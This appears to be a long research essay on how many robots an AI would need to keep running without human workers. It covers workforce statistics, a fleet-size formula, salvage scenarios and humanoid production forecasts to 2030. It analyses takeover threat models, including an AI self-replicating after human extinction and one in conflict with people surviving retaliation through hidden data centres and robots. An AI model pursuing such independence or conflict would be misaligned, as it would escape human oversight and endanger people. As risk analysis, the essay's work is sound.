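Starship's delivery robots are one of two examples behind Lee's slow forecast. In his debate with Cotra, Lee recalled seeing them at George Mason University six years earlier, when the wheeled boxes carried lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. He wrote then that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a combination of repairs, human labour and thin profit margins.

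His other example is the self-driving car company Waymo. He said its software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and people thought they could predict when it would reach 99.99%. That turned out to be very hard. He doesn't think a humanoid will be economically viable if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory.

Starship's experience is weaker evidence about an AI that has lost its human workforce than about a business. A delivery robot competes with couriers on bicycles, so a company may abandon a robot that works if a courier is cheaper. An AI without people would have no cheaper worker available, and could use any robot that produced more labour than it consumed. This standard is still demanding, but it is easier to meet than delivering food at a profit.

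The Waymo comparison is harder to dismiss. AgiBot reached 99.99% within months, but at fixed workstations, where engineers could remove causes of failure one by one. Repair work is more like driving, where a car meets strange situations on every street. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* that when robots face tasks they aren't well trained for, "the system falls apart rapidly". However, Waymo has to avoid killing people, whereas a robot in an empty factory can drop things without endangering anyone.

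A large, cheap fleet could also tolerate many breakdowns. Lee partly agrees. He said that if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could get by with robots that broke down once a week by constantly repairing or replacing them. But he thinks a real industry would need vastly more robots. In his remark about bigger knobs for robots with poor hands, he also assumed that the robots were reliable.

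Spare robots greatly reduce the time a site goes without a working robot, as long as failures are independent. If each robot is out of action 10% of the time, a remote mine that relies on one robot for repairs has none available for 876 hours a year. With two robots, both are out for about 88 hours, and with three, all are out for about 9. A larger fleet could also give each robot lighter loads, so its gearboxes would last longer.

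But failures often have a common cause. A faulty software update or a bad batch of bearings could stop all three robots at once, along with thousands of others that were supposed to repair them. Extra robots also do little to limit the damage from a botched task. Li Long, who runs the robotics business at Longcheer, told Zhang that a single malfunction can disrupt an entire production line. If a robot ruined the only large transformer at a power station, the transformer would be harder to replace than the robot.

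## How many robots it would take to replace the workers

To keep AI running without people, robots would have to do all the physical work that people now do for it. Nobody appears to have measured how much work that is, but employment statistics give a rough idea, and a short formula converts the number of workers into the number of robots needed.

### Workers in the industries AI relies on

About 3.6 billion people have jobs, based on figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026) reports that 186 million people are unemployed, or 4.9% of the labour force. The table shows how many people work in the sectors that matter most to AI.

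| Sector | Workers worldwide |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | about 460 million |
| Construction | about 250 million |
| Repair and maintenance | at least 65 million |
| Small-scale mining | at least 45 million |
| Electric power | 22.6 million |
| Mining | about 21 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. For example, someone who builds power plants is counted under both power and construction.

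The figures also vary in quality. The power figure is the most reliable and comes from *World Energy Employment 2025* (2025), by the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. The mining figure is an ILO projection cited on a commercial website, in Farmonaut's *Mining “21.4 Million” ILO*. It can't include most small-scale miners, since the World Bank's *A new era of renewal in artisanal mining* (2025) counts at least 45 million of them.

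The totals for manufacturing and construction are indirect estimates. Circle Economy's *Employment in the Circular Economy* (2025), also the source for repair, counts 34.8 million manufacturing workers and 7.7 million construction workers who repair, reuse or recycle things. According to PAGE's *Measuring employment in the circular economy*, manufacturing is 7.5% circular and construction 3.1%. If those percentages refer to jobs, dividing the worker counts by them gives totals of about 464 million people in manufacturing and 248 million in construction. IEA figures for 2019 imply 350 to 420 million in manufacturing and 250 to 300 million in construction, so the estimates are at least roughly right.

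Counting workers can greatly overstate the labour a product needs, because many people still use slow methods. *Rising mineral prices trigger artisanal and small-scale mining 'explosion'* puts the number of small-scale miners at 40.5 million, compared with 7 million in industrial mining in 2013, but small-scale mines produced about 20% of the world's gold.

Solar power has a similar divide between small and large installations. Rooftop and other small installations make up 43% of solar capacity but two thirds of solar jobs, according to the IEA, partly because each roof needs its own design, permit and sale. An AI with no customers could put all its solar capacity in large farms, which need about a third as many workers per megawatt as small installations.

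### How many of them work for AI

One way to estimate AI's share of an industry's workers is to assume that they serve each customer in proportion to how much it buys. In the power sector, 7.3 million people build plants and grids, and 3.5 million make the equipment. The other 11.9 million mostly run and maintain the system or supply it with fuel and parts. If AI used 2% of the world's electricity, its share of that last group would be about 240,000 people.

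AI's share of the building work is probably larger, because its demand for power is growing quickly. The International Institute of Refrigeration's summary of IEA projections, *World Energy Outlook 2025*, attributes less than 10% of the growth in electricity demand to data centres and AI. Ten percent of the people who build plants and make equipment would be about 1.1 million, which brings the total for power to 1.3 million.

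The other sectors are harder to estimate. If AI took up 1% of the work in manufacturing, construction, industrial mining and repair, that would add 8 million people and bring the total to about 9 million. The 1% is a guess. At 0.5% the total would be about 5 million, and at 3% about 25 million.

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population. She didn't say how she arrived at that number, and Lee didn't object. It is higher than the 9 million above, but she was asking something different, which was how many people could die without affecting the AIs. A data centre that uses 2% of a grid's electricity still needs the whole power line that leads to it. An AI company that buys a tenth of a supplier's chemicals can't count on a tenth of the supplier's staff being enough, since the plant may not run at all with so few.

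An AI without people would also have no use for farms, hospitals or schools, and it could abandon any part of the grid that served only homes. The labor saved might outweigh the extra workers in Cotra's count, but nobody knows by how much.

The two also disagreed about how many people a highly automated AI economy would still need. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might do nearly everything, with only thousands of people doing the rest. Lee rejected that because the remaining tasks are scattered across so many places. He said at one point that the economy would need tens of millions of people, and later that he didn't know whether the number was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

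### Why there is no proper count

Cotra said in the debate that she was "craving" a detailed map of the people, machines and power plants behind AI, and that she didn't know how many workers are involved today. There is no count partly because governments sort workers by industry and not by who ends up using the product, so employment statistics count a copper miner the same way whether the copper goes into a data centre or a kettle.

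Anyone counting the workers also has to decide which suppliers to include. The IEA counts people who build power plants but leaves out those who make the steel for them. A count for AI would need to include the steelworkers and the people who make the steelworks' furnaces and ore trucks. Collier said in the debate that she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy.

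An *input-output table* gives official statistics on what each industry buys from every other industry. A researcher could use one to trace spending on data centres back through the suppliers. But these tables group spending into broad categories. A category might combine a firm that makes an irreplaceable chemical for chip factories with one that makes shampoo, and the table wouldn't show which of them AI could do without.

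### From workers to robots

The number of robots that could replace a given number of workers is roughly

N = L × 2,000 / (8,760 × A × s)

where L is the number of workers and 2,000 is the hours that each works in a year. A year has 8,760 hours, A is the robots' availability, and s is their speed compared with a person. A robot that matched human speed and never stopped would do the work of more than four people, because it wouldn't sleep or take weekends off.

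This example uses ten million workers, which is close to the estimate above and at the bottom of Cotra's range. Replacing them would take about 8 million slow robots with A = 0.7 and s = 0.4, which is about the speed of the humanoids that load wheel bearings at ZhaoFeng. With fast robots that have A = 0.9 and s = 1, it would take about 2.5 million.

Both numbers are too low, because the robots would also spend time repairing each other, travelling between sites and making new robots to replace the ones that wear out. If this takes up a share *h* of their working hours, the fleet has to be larger by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*).

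If a robot breaks down every 1,000 hours and its spare parts take a lot of labour, repair work would take up 14% of the robots' working time, which is a reasonable estimate for the slow fleet. Fast robots that repaired a fault in four hours and needed 20 hours of labour for the part would spend about 2% of their time on repairs.

If making a replacement robot took 1,000 hours of human labour, counting everything from mining onwards, slow robots would need 2,500 hours to do the same work. A slow robot that lasted three years would work about 18,400 hours, so it would spend 14% of that time making its successor. A fast robot that lasted ten years would spend about 1%. The figures for travel are guesses.

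| | Slow robots | Fast robots |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Speed compared with a person | 0.4 | 1 |
| Robots needed for the work alone | 8.2 million | 2.5 million |
| Time spent on repairs | 14% | 2% |
| Time spent travelling | 20% | 5% |
| Time spent making replacements | 14% | 1% |
| Time left for other work | 52% | 92% |
| **Robots needed in total** | **16 million** | **2.8 million** |

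Even 2.8 million robots is a lot compared with current production. At 10,000 humanoids a year, the example rate Cotra used in the debate, making that many would take 280 years, though production is growing.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts with the slow fleet of 16 million and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Robots needed |
|---|---|
| Availability rises from 0.7 to 0.9 | 12 million |
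| Repairs, travel and replacements take 8% of the time, down from 48% | 9 million |
| Speed rises from 0.4 to 1 | 6 million |
| Only a third of the work needs a body | 5 million |
| The fleet has to replace 1 million workers | 1.6 million |
| The fleet has to replace 50 million workers | 78 million |

The number of workers is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate, because nobody knows it to within a factor of ten. Better statistics on workers would therefore narrow the estimate more than better measurements of robots would. Among the robots' qualities, speed affects the estimate most.

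The fourth row accounts for desk work, which software can do without a robot. The IEA classes 29% of energy workers as managers, professionals, or service and support staff, and most of them probably work at a desk. Binder's estimate would leave even less work for robots, because he found that only about a third of the tasks in the industries he studied need movement and dexterity. If he is right, replacing ten million workers would take about 5 million slow robots or 900,000 fast ones.

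These estimates could be wrong if the robots are unreliable. Even if spare parts took little labour, a slow robot that broke down every 100 hours would have only about 6% of its time left after repairs, travel and replacements, and the fleet would need well over 100 million robots.

The formula also ignores distance, which is Lee's main concern. Suppose AI relied on a million small sites, such as electrical substations and pumping stations, and each needed an hour of human work a week. That adds up to only 26,000 full-time jobs, which about 21,000 slow robots could do. If every site had to keep its own robot, a million would be needed. But if self-driving vans carried the robots around, and each visit involved three hours of travel, one robot could cover about 21 sites and 47,000 would be enough. Scattered work therefore raises the number mainly at places that are hard to reach, such as a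 mine in the Andes, which would need its own robots and one or two spares.

### Running, replacing and growing

The amount of work also depends on whether the AI aims to keep its existing machines running, replace them as they wear out, or grow.

| Target | Work for the fleet | Work it could skip | How long the AI would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | Power, cooling, repairs from stocks of parts | Chipmaking, most mining and construction | Until its chips wear out |
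| Replace | The whole chain from mine to data centre | Expansion | Indefinitely, at the same size |
| Grow | The whole chain, plus new mines, factories, power plants and robots | Nothing in the chain | Indefinitely, with more and more copies |

About half of power-sector workers build things or make equipment, and the other half keep the system going. If the ten million workers in the illustration divided the same way, a slow fleet would need around 8 million robots to meet the first target of keeping existing machines running, compared with 16 million to do everything.

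The share of workers who operate and maintain existing equipment varies a lot between energy technologies. Most jobs in grids and fossil-fuel plants are in operation and maintenance, but the IEA finds that 70% of workers in low-emissions generation develop and build new projects. In nuclear power, about 30% of workers worldwide operate and maintain existing plants, but in North America and Europe more than half do. An AI that took over a finished fleet of solar farms and reactors might therefore keep them running for a while with few robots.

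Replacing equipment as it wears out requires every step of the supply chain, but each step can run slowly. If a machine lasts T years, the robots have to build 1/T of the stock each year to keep it constant, and roughly 1/T + g to grow it at a rate g. Chips last about six years, so an AI would have to build 17% of its stock each year to keep the number constant, and 27%, or 1.6 times as many, to grow it by 10% a year. A power plant might last 30 years, so the AI would have to build about 3% of the stock each year to keep it constant, and 13%, or four times as many, to grow it by 10%.

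Growth therefore adds most to the work of building long-lasting things, such as power plants, factories and mines. This makes it harder for an AI to do without human workers, because construction is among the least automated work in the chain.

To be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, AIs must be able to keep making more copies of themselves. Cotra suggests that they could do this at first without new hardware, by making their software more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once they could no longer improve the software enough, they would have to build more chips, and eventually find new raw materials and sources of power as the old ones ran short. They might also have to cope with their own pollution and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

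Some estimates of the fleet are much larger. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI in conflict with people would need robotic infrastructure comparable in size to the world economy, with enough hidden data centres and autonomous robots to survive any retaliation. Replacing all 3.6 billion workers would take about 1 billion fast robots or 6 billion slow ones. But an AI could drop much of that work, so even a very cautious AI should need far fewer robots.

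An AI wouldn't need its full fleet on the first day either. Its chips would last several years, and a smaller fleet could keep the power on during that time while building more robots. It couldn't wait long, though. If the robots wore out after three years, as in the slow case, the fleet would have to start building replacements well before the chips failed.

### Living off salvage

Some people think that a handful of robots might be enough, or even a single one. They imagine that everyone has died, leaving an AI on one server with a roomful of equipment, some rooftop solar panels and one dexterous robot. The robot would build a crude second robot from old car parts, those two would build two more, and so on. After 23 doublings, there would be more than 8 million robots.

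The AI would inherit a lot of useful equipment. Solar panels typically last 25 to 30 years, and there would be billions of chips in abandoned cars, phones and data centres. The AI could also use simpler methods than companies do, because without competitors it wouldn't have to make things cheaply in large numbers. To make chips, for example, it could use *electron-beam lithography*, which draws a circuit on the wafer with a beam of electrons. This is far too slow for a commercial factory, but it doesn't require extreme ultraviolet machines, which depend on thousands of suppliers.

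Sceptics reply that the robot and its panels would wear out long before it could make a chip. Modern parts have to fit together precisely, and a robot made from scrap would be clumsier than the one that built it. If each generation was a little worse than the last, the process would soon stop. Building the copies would also wear out the original, and if there were only one robot, one bad fall could end the process.

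The precision problem is serious but can probably be overcome. Machinists have long known how to make tools more accurate than the ones they started with. For instance, they can produce a very flat surface by grinding three rough plates against each other in turn. A robot that knew such methods could build good machine tools, then use them to build better robots. The danger from accidents would also shrink quickly as the number of robots grew, and an AI might find a thousand finished robots in a factory or warehouse.

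Chips are the harder problem. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* also names chip factories as the main difficulty in building robotic infrastructure. Electron-beam lithography replaces only one of the hundreds of steps in making a chip. The AI would still need pure silicon, clean chemicals, vacuum pumps, and machines to deposit and etch each layer, and each of these has its own suppliers.

But salvage could give a small AI population a lot of time to work on this. If the AI ran only a tenth of the world's AI chips at a time and kept the rest as spares, and each chip lasted six years in use, the supply would last 60 years. The real figure would be lower because some components deteriorate even in storage, but it could still be decades.

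The number of robots an AI could run depends partly on how much computing each one needs. If a computer like the one in a self-driving car is enough, the AI could salvage plenty of them. If controlling one robot takes thousands of GPUs, the AI would run short of chips long before it had millions of robots. Small, fast networks already control some humanoids, which makes the lower requirement more likely, at least for routine work. Planning an unfamiliar repair might take much more computing.

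A small fleet of robots therefore seems much better suited to keeping an AI running than to rebuilding industry. If 500 people could maintain one large data centre and its solar farm, about 400 slow robots could do the same work, and a few thousand more would provide spare parts for years. Making new chips would mean recreating dozens of industries with makeshift tools, and nobody has shown that even a very intelligent AI could do that before its salvaged hardware failed.

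## Humanoid programmes and the limits on production

Robot makers will probably ship a little over 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Replacing ten million workers might require 2.8 million fast robots or 16 million slow ones. At the 2026 rate, the fast robots would take 56 years to build and the slow ones 320 years. But output has roughly tripled in a year, so the current rate matters less than how long the growth can continue and what might stop it.

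### Why the counts differ

Estimates of the number of humanoids sold or shipped in 2025 range from 7,000 to about 18,000. The lowest comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. According to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), the IFR counted only robots sold for industrial and professional use, not those for consumers or armies. To qualify, a robot had to look human and work autonomously in a place designed for people, but it didn't need legs.

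Other estimates are broader. The research firm Omdia counted roughly 13,000, according to Ngo (2026) in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* puts installations at 16,000. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) implies the highest figure, about 18,000, because it reports that Chinese makers shipped 14,400 humanoids, or about 80% of the world total.

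The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoid robots for the first half of 2026, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), while Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000. Most of the gap comes from the two largest makers. Smart Analytics Global counted 8,400 robots from AgiBot and 5,900 from Unitree, while Counterpoint counted about 9,700 and just over 7,000.

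Companies also disagree about whether robots on wheels count as humanoids. AgiBot's G series has a human-like upper body on a wheeled base, and Unitree has complained for months that its rival counts such robots as humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). The distinction hardly matters for running an industry, because a robot with two good arms can do most factory work on wheels.

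Production figures can also exceed sales. El Diario Web reports that Unitree recently boasted of having made 18,000 two-legged robots. Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists 5,632 humanoids sold from 2023 to 2025. Unitree sold about 7,000 more in the first half of 2026. The other 5,400 or so presumably include robots built over the summer and some still in stock or in Unitree's own laboratories.

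The counts all show fast growth. According to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), makers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. They need to ship fewer than 12,000 more in the last quarter to reach the 50,000 that Counterpoint Research forecast for the year.

Industrial robots, most of which are arms, are still far more common than humanoids. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025 and now have 5 million in use, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation expects another 655,000 installations in 2026, or about 13 for every humanoid shipped.

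### The main programmes

The table below covers eight makers. Most shipment figures come from Counterpoint's counts. Unitree's price comes from eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*, and the number for Figure comes from Omdia, as reported by Fortune (2026). Agility's output comes from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI. Dashes mark missing figures.

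| Maker | Output | Price | Main uses so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, China | 9,700 in the first half of 2026 | about $30,000 at most, on average | Shows, visitor guides, research, some factory work |
| Unitree, China | over 7,000 in the first half of 2026 | about $25,000 on average | Research, education, entertainment |
| UBTech, China | about 4,100 in nine months of 2026 | – | Reception desks, exhibitions, car and electronics factories |
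| Tesla, US | not published | $20,000 suggested, not confirmed | Collecting training data |
| Figure, US | a few hundred at most in 2025 | – | Car factory work, home trials |
| Agility, US | 150–500 a year | – | Warehouses |
| Apptronik, US | – | rented | Factory and warehouse trials |
| Boston Dynamics, US | – | – | Chip factory trial planned for 2027 |

AgiBot built its 20,000th robot in September 2026. Its models include the wheeled G series, which handled tablets in the Longcheer trial, and the small X2, which companies often rent for performances. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was nearly $294 million, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). Dividing that by 9,700 robots gives the $30,000 in the table. The true average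 price is probably lower, because AgiBot has other income.

The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, according to eWeek, but much of the fall reflects a switch to a smaller robot. Unitree's only humanoid in 2023 was the H1. The smaller G1 followed in 2024 and now makes up most of its shipments. The 2023 average is also based on very few sales. *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, 2026) reports that Unitree earned 2.97 million yuan from humanoids that year, which at 593,400 yuan each comes to five robots. eWeek puts Unitree's profit margin at nearly 60%. If its humanoids have that margin, each costs only about $10,000 to make.

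UBTech sells its Walker S humanoids to carmakers and electronics factories, and raised its 2026 target for them from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. The company shipped about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year and about 3,200 in the third quarter. IT之家 attributes the jump partly to a new series with a lifelike appearance, meant for reception desks and exhibitions. UBTech would need an exceptionally strong final quarter to meet the Walker S target.

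Tesla has the largest plans. In October 2026 it began what chief executive Elon Musk called early production of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, on a line designed for a million robots a year. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus el mismo día* (2026) reports that Tesla hasn't published a price or said how many robots it has built. Musk had suggested about $20,000, but iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026) reports that this price is unconfirmed and that Tesla hasn't yet shown the latest version in public.

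Musk expects Tesla's humanoid production line to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach full speed, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). Outside customers will not get robots until about the end of 2027, when Tesla hopes to have solved the remaining problems with reliability and service life. The first robots will go to an "Optimus Academy", where 10,000 to 20,000 of them will practise tasks, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla gets driving data from millions of customers' cars, but it has no such fleet of robots, so it has to build one just to collect data.

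The other American programmes are much smaller. Apptronik has agreed to supply the logistics company GXO with up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years. GXO would pay for them as a service only if trials starting in 2027 succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to be able to make 30,000 robots a year in the United States by 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *With Chinese humanoid robots banned from U.S., can Atlas chart a path*.

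### How many do productive work

Only about 18% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to factories and warehouses. El Diario Web reports that 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and data collection, 19% to guiding people in public places, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. Smart Analytics Global reported that over 70% went to "industrial and commercial" uses, but that category could include robots hired to dance in shopping centres.

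Eighteen percent of 22,000 is about 4,000 robots. Even if they all worked around the clock like the slow robots in the fleet estimate, they would replace only about 2,500 people. They almost certainly do less. IT之家 reports that factory and warehouse deployments were still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter, and that theme parks, shops and similar places accounted for most of the growth. Susanne Bieller of the IFR told The Straits Times that carmakers have only single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants.

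Robots that collect data might help later robots do useful work, but most of the growth in shipments so far has added very little industrial labour.

### Growth rates in peace and war

Denain and Rivière asked how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They started with existing trends:

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
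| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, makers would produce about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this very speculative. The trend began with a few hundred robots, and most buyers so far have wanted them for research or marketing. Growth has already slowed a little, since an increase from 16,000 in 2025 to 50,000 in 2026 means production doubled about every seven months. The quadruped trend is more reliable, because it started from a larger base and companies use these robots for inspection and security.

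Next they looked at what happened to other industries when demand suddenly jumped. In the table, a growth rate of 2.8 means each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The last column is the second rate divided by the first.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
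| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They took a speed-up factor of 1.4 to 2.2 from the most comparable cases. Quadruped output, for example, now grows about 2.3-fold a year. With that speed-up, it would grow 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold a year, doubling every five to seven months, which is close to their own estimate of five to eight months.

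For humanoids, they assumed that growth would first slow to a doubling every nine months, taking production to about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. That still looks about right, because production in the third quarter of 2026 ran at 64,000 a year, and doubling every nine months from there would give about 230,000 a year by then. If demand then surged, three years of growth at wartime rates would take output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

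The choice of cases greatly affects the result. After three years, output would be 2.7 times higher than on the old trend with a speed-up of 1.4, and more than 10 times higher with a speed-up of 2.2. These cases are probably optimistic, because wartime governments could order whole industries to switch products. But a robot that could replace a worker at a fraction of the cost might attract more investment than any product in the table did.

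### Building the factories

Denain and Rivière also looked at factories and parts, because growth rates from other industries don't show what would limit robot production. Tesla took eight months to go from breaking ground in Shanghai to making its first trial cars. Denain and Rivière think that, with unlimited money, a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant instead could take six to ten months.

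For a new kind of product, learning to run a factory can take longer than equipping it, as Tesla's Fremont plant shows. The last Model S and Model X cars left the line there in early May 2026, and Tesla was making robots in the same space by late October. But the robot line needs at least another year to reach full speed. IT之家's *特斯拉开始在弗里蒙特工厂生产 Optimus 人形机器人* (2026) reports that Musk said Tesla has about 10,000 details to get right.

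The amount of factory space is harder to estimate. Agility's factory in Oregon, RoboFab, has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assumed that such a factory could make 60% of its target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is similar to a car factory. At this rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.

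RoboFab has fallen far short of its target. At its actual output of at most 500 robots a year, the same calculation gives 1.4 billion square feet, about 13 times as much. The low output may simply reflect a lack of orders, and the comparison with car factories supports the smaller estimate. But no humanoid factory has yet shown that it can match a car factory's output per square foot.

### Gearboxes and other parts

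Electric motors spin fast but turn weakly. A *reducer* is the precision gearbox that converts this into the slow, strong movement a joint needs, and a humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. To find out which parts would run short first, Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number in a typical humanoid:

| Part | Humanoids a year that world output could supply |
|---|---|
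| Planetary reducers, for joints that carry heavy loads | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for small joints such as wrists | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint positions | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million of each |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
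| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid needs six, so current output limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful enough to support a hundredfold increase in robot production.

The limit of 500,000 assumes that robot makers could buy every suitable reducer in the world, including those that now go into industrial arms and other machines. In practice they would get only some of them. The estimate also assumes a cheap to mid-range humanoid without very dexterous hands. More complex hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more. The reducers in fingers are also much smaller than those in other joints, so existing factories may not be able to make enough of them. The limit might therefore be lower for robots that could take over difficult repairs.

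The count also depends heavily on the design. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the demand for robot parts is nearly impossible to estimate because no standard parts list exists and supply data is poor. humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) describes gears that reduce a motor's speed by a factor of 50 to 160 in a robot's arms but only 5 to 10 in its legs. If precision reducers ran short, engineers could probably use stronger motors with simpler gears in more of the joints, though this would add some weight and use more energy.

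Manufacturers can also make more reducers. The parts need to be accurate to within micrometres, but they are far easier to make than chips and don't need a cleanroom. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans, and think a surge in demand could increase it by a factor of 10 to 30. At recent growth rates, humanoid production would reach today's limit in 2028. By then the limit should have risen to about a million, so reducers may slow the growth of humanoid production without stopping it.

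### What a surge could deliver by 2030

Suppose robots became good enough at the end of 2027 to create almost unlimited demand. Denain and Rivière think much of 2028 would go into building factories, leaving about two years of fast production. They estimate that by the end of 2030:

- 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable.
- 5 to 10 million a year is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time.
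- More than 15 million a year would take unusually good luck, and probably simple hands.

Makers could build the fast fleet of 2.8 million robots in under a year at a rate of 3 million a year, and the slow fleet of 16 million in under two years at 10 million a year. These estimates assume human-run factories and don't include any help robots could give in building more robots.

Production also has to keep up with wear. If makers build P robots a year and each lasts T years, the fleet cannot grow beyond P × T. The slow robots last three years, so maintaining a fleet of 16 million would take 5.3 million new robots a year. The fast ones last ten years, so maintaining 2.8 million would take only 280,000 a year, which is within today's reducer limit. Making robots last longer could therefore relieve a gearbox shortage as much as building new gearbox factories would.

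The starting assumption is the weakest part of this scenario. A robot that succeeds 98% of the time at one workstation won't create unlimited demand, and nobody knows whether much better robots will exist by the end of 2027. If they arrive later, the timetable moves back, although makers would start from a higher output.

### Forecasts and their record

Banks and research firms mostly expect less than this, because they don't assume a sudden leap in what robots can do. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese makers to ship 446,000 humanoids a year by 2030, according to a page published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). The forecast excludes prototypes and robots that companies make for their own use. The research firm IDC gives its forecast in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), and The Straits Times reports one from Bank of America.

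| Forecaster | Humanoids in 2026 | Humanoids a year by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, China only | 50,000 | 446,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | 60,000 | 500,000 |
| IDC | – | over 510,000 |
| Bank of America | 90,000 | 1.2 million |

Growing from 50,000 to 500,000 in four years means doubling about every 14 months, half as fast as in the past year. Bank of America's forecast for 2030 implies doubling every ten or eleven months.

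Such forecasts have a mixed record. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for 2026 shipments in China from 28,000 to 50,000 in the middle of the year. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 for 2026 looks far too high. To reach it, makers would have to ship 52,000 humanoids in the last three months of the year, more than in the previous nine.

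Forecasts of what the robots would do look less accurate than forecasts of how many would be installed. Counterpoint Research expected total installations to pass 100,000 by 2027, which is likely. But it also expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72% of the robots installed in 2027, four times the share that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026.

Company targets deserve even more caution. Tesla wants to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, or just over a million a year. If Optimus needed the same reducers as the robot in Denain and Rivière's parts list, that would take twice the world's current supply of two types of reducer. Tesla approved three companies as mass-production suppliers in September, according to Teslarati, so it is preparing for larger volumes. But it is starting from very low ones. Tesla had nearly 5% of the market in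 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News, which would be about 800 robots, while Omdia put its shipments at a few hundred or less.

Many of the people making these predictions stand to gain from optimism. Robot makers need investors to pay for factories years before demand is certain. Unitree's share sale in August valued the company at 219 times its 2025 earnings, according to Global Times' *Unitree set for STAR Market listing on August 19* (2026). Leju has applied to list its shares and AgiBot is preparing to, according to The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing*. Investment banks earn fees from such sales, and research firms sell reports to companies that want to enter the market. These incentives are a reason to trust counts of delivered robots over plans, though they don't make the forecasts wrong, and Morgan Stanley's first forecast for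 2026 was too low.

### Production in China

Chinese companies shipped 80% to 90% of the world's humanoids in 2025, depending on the count, and over 97% in the first half of 2026, according to WAM. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, but AgiBot and Unitree accounted for about three quarters of the world's shipments in that half-year. Suppliers, assemblers and customers are often close together, so they can test and change a part quickly. Since China also builds factories faster, a surge in production would almost certainly start there.

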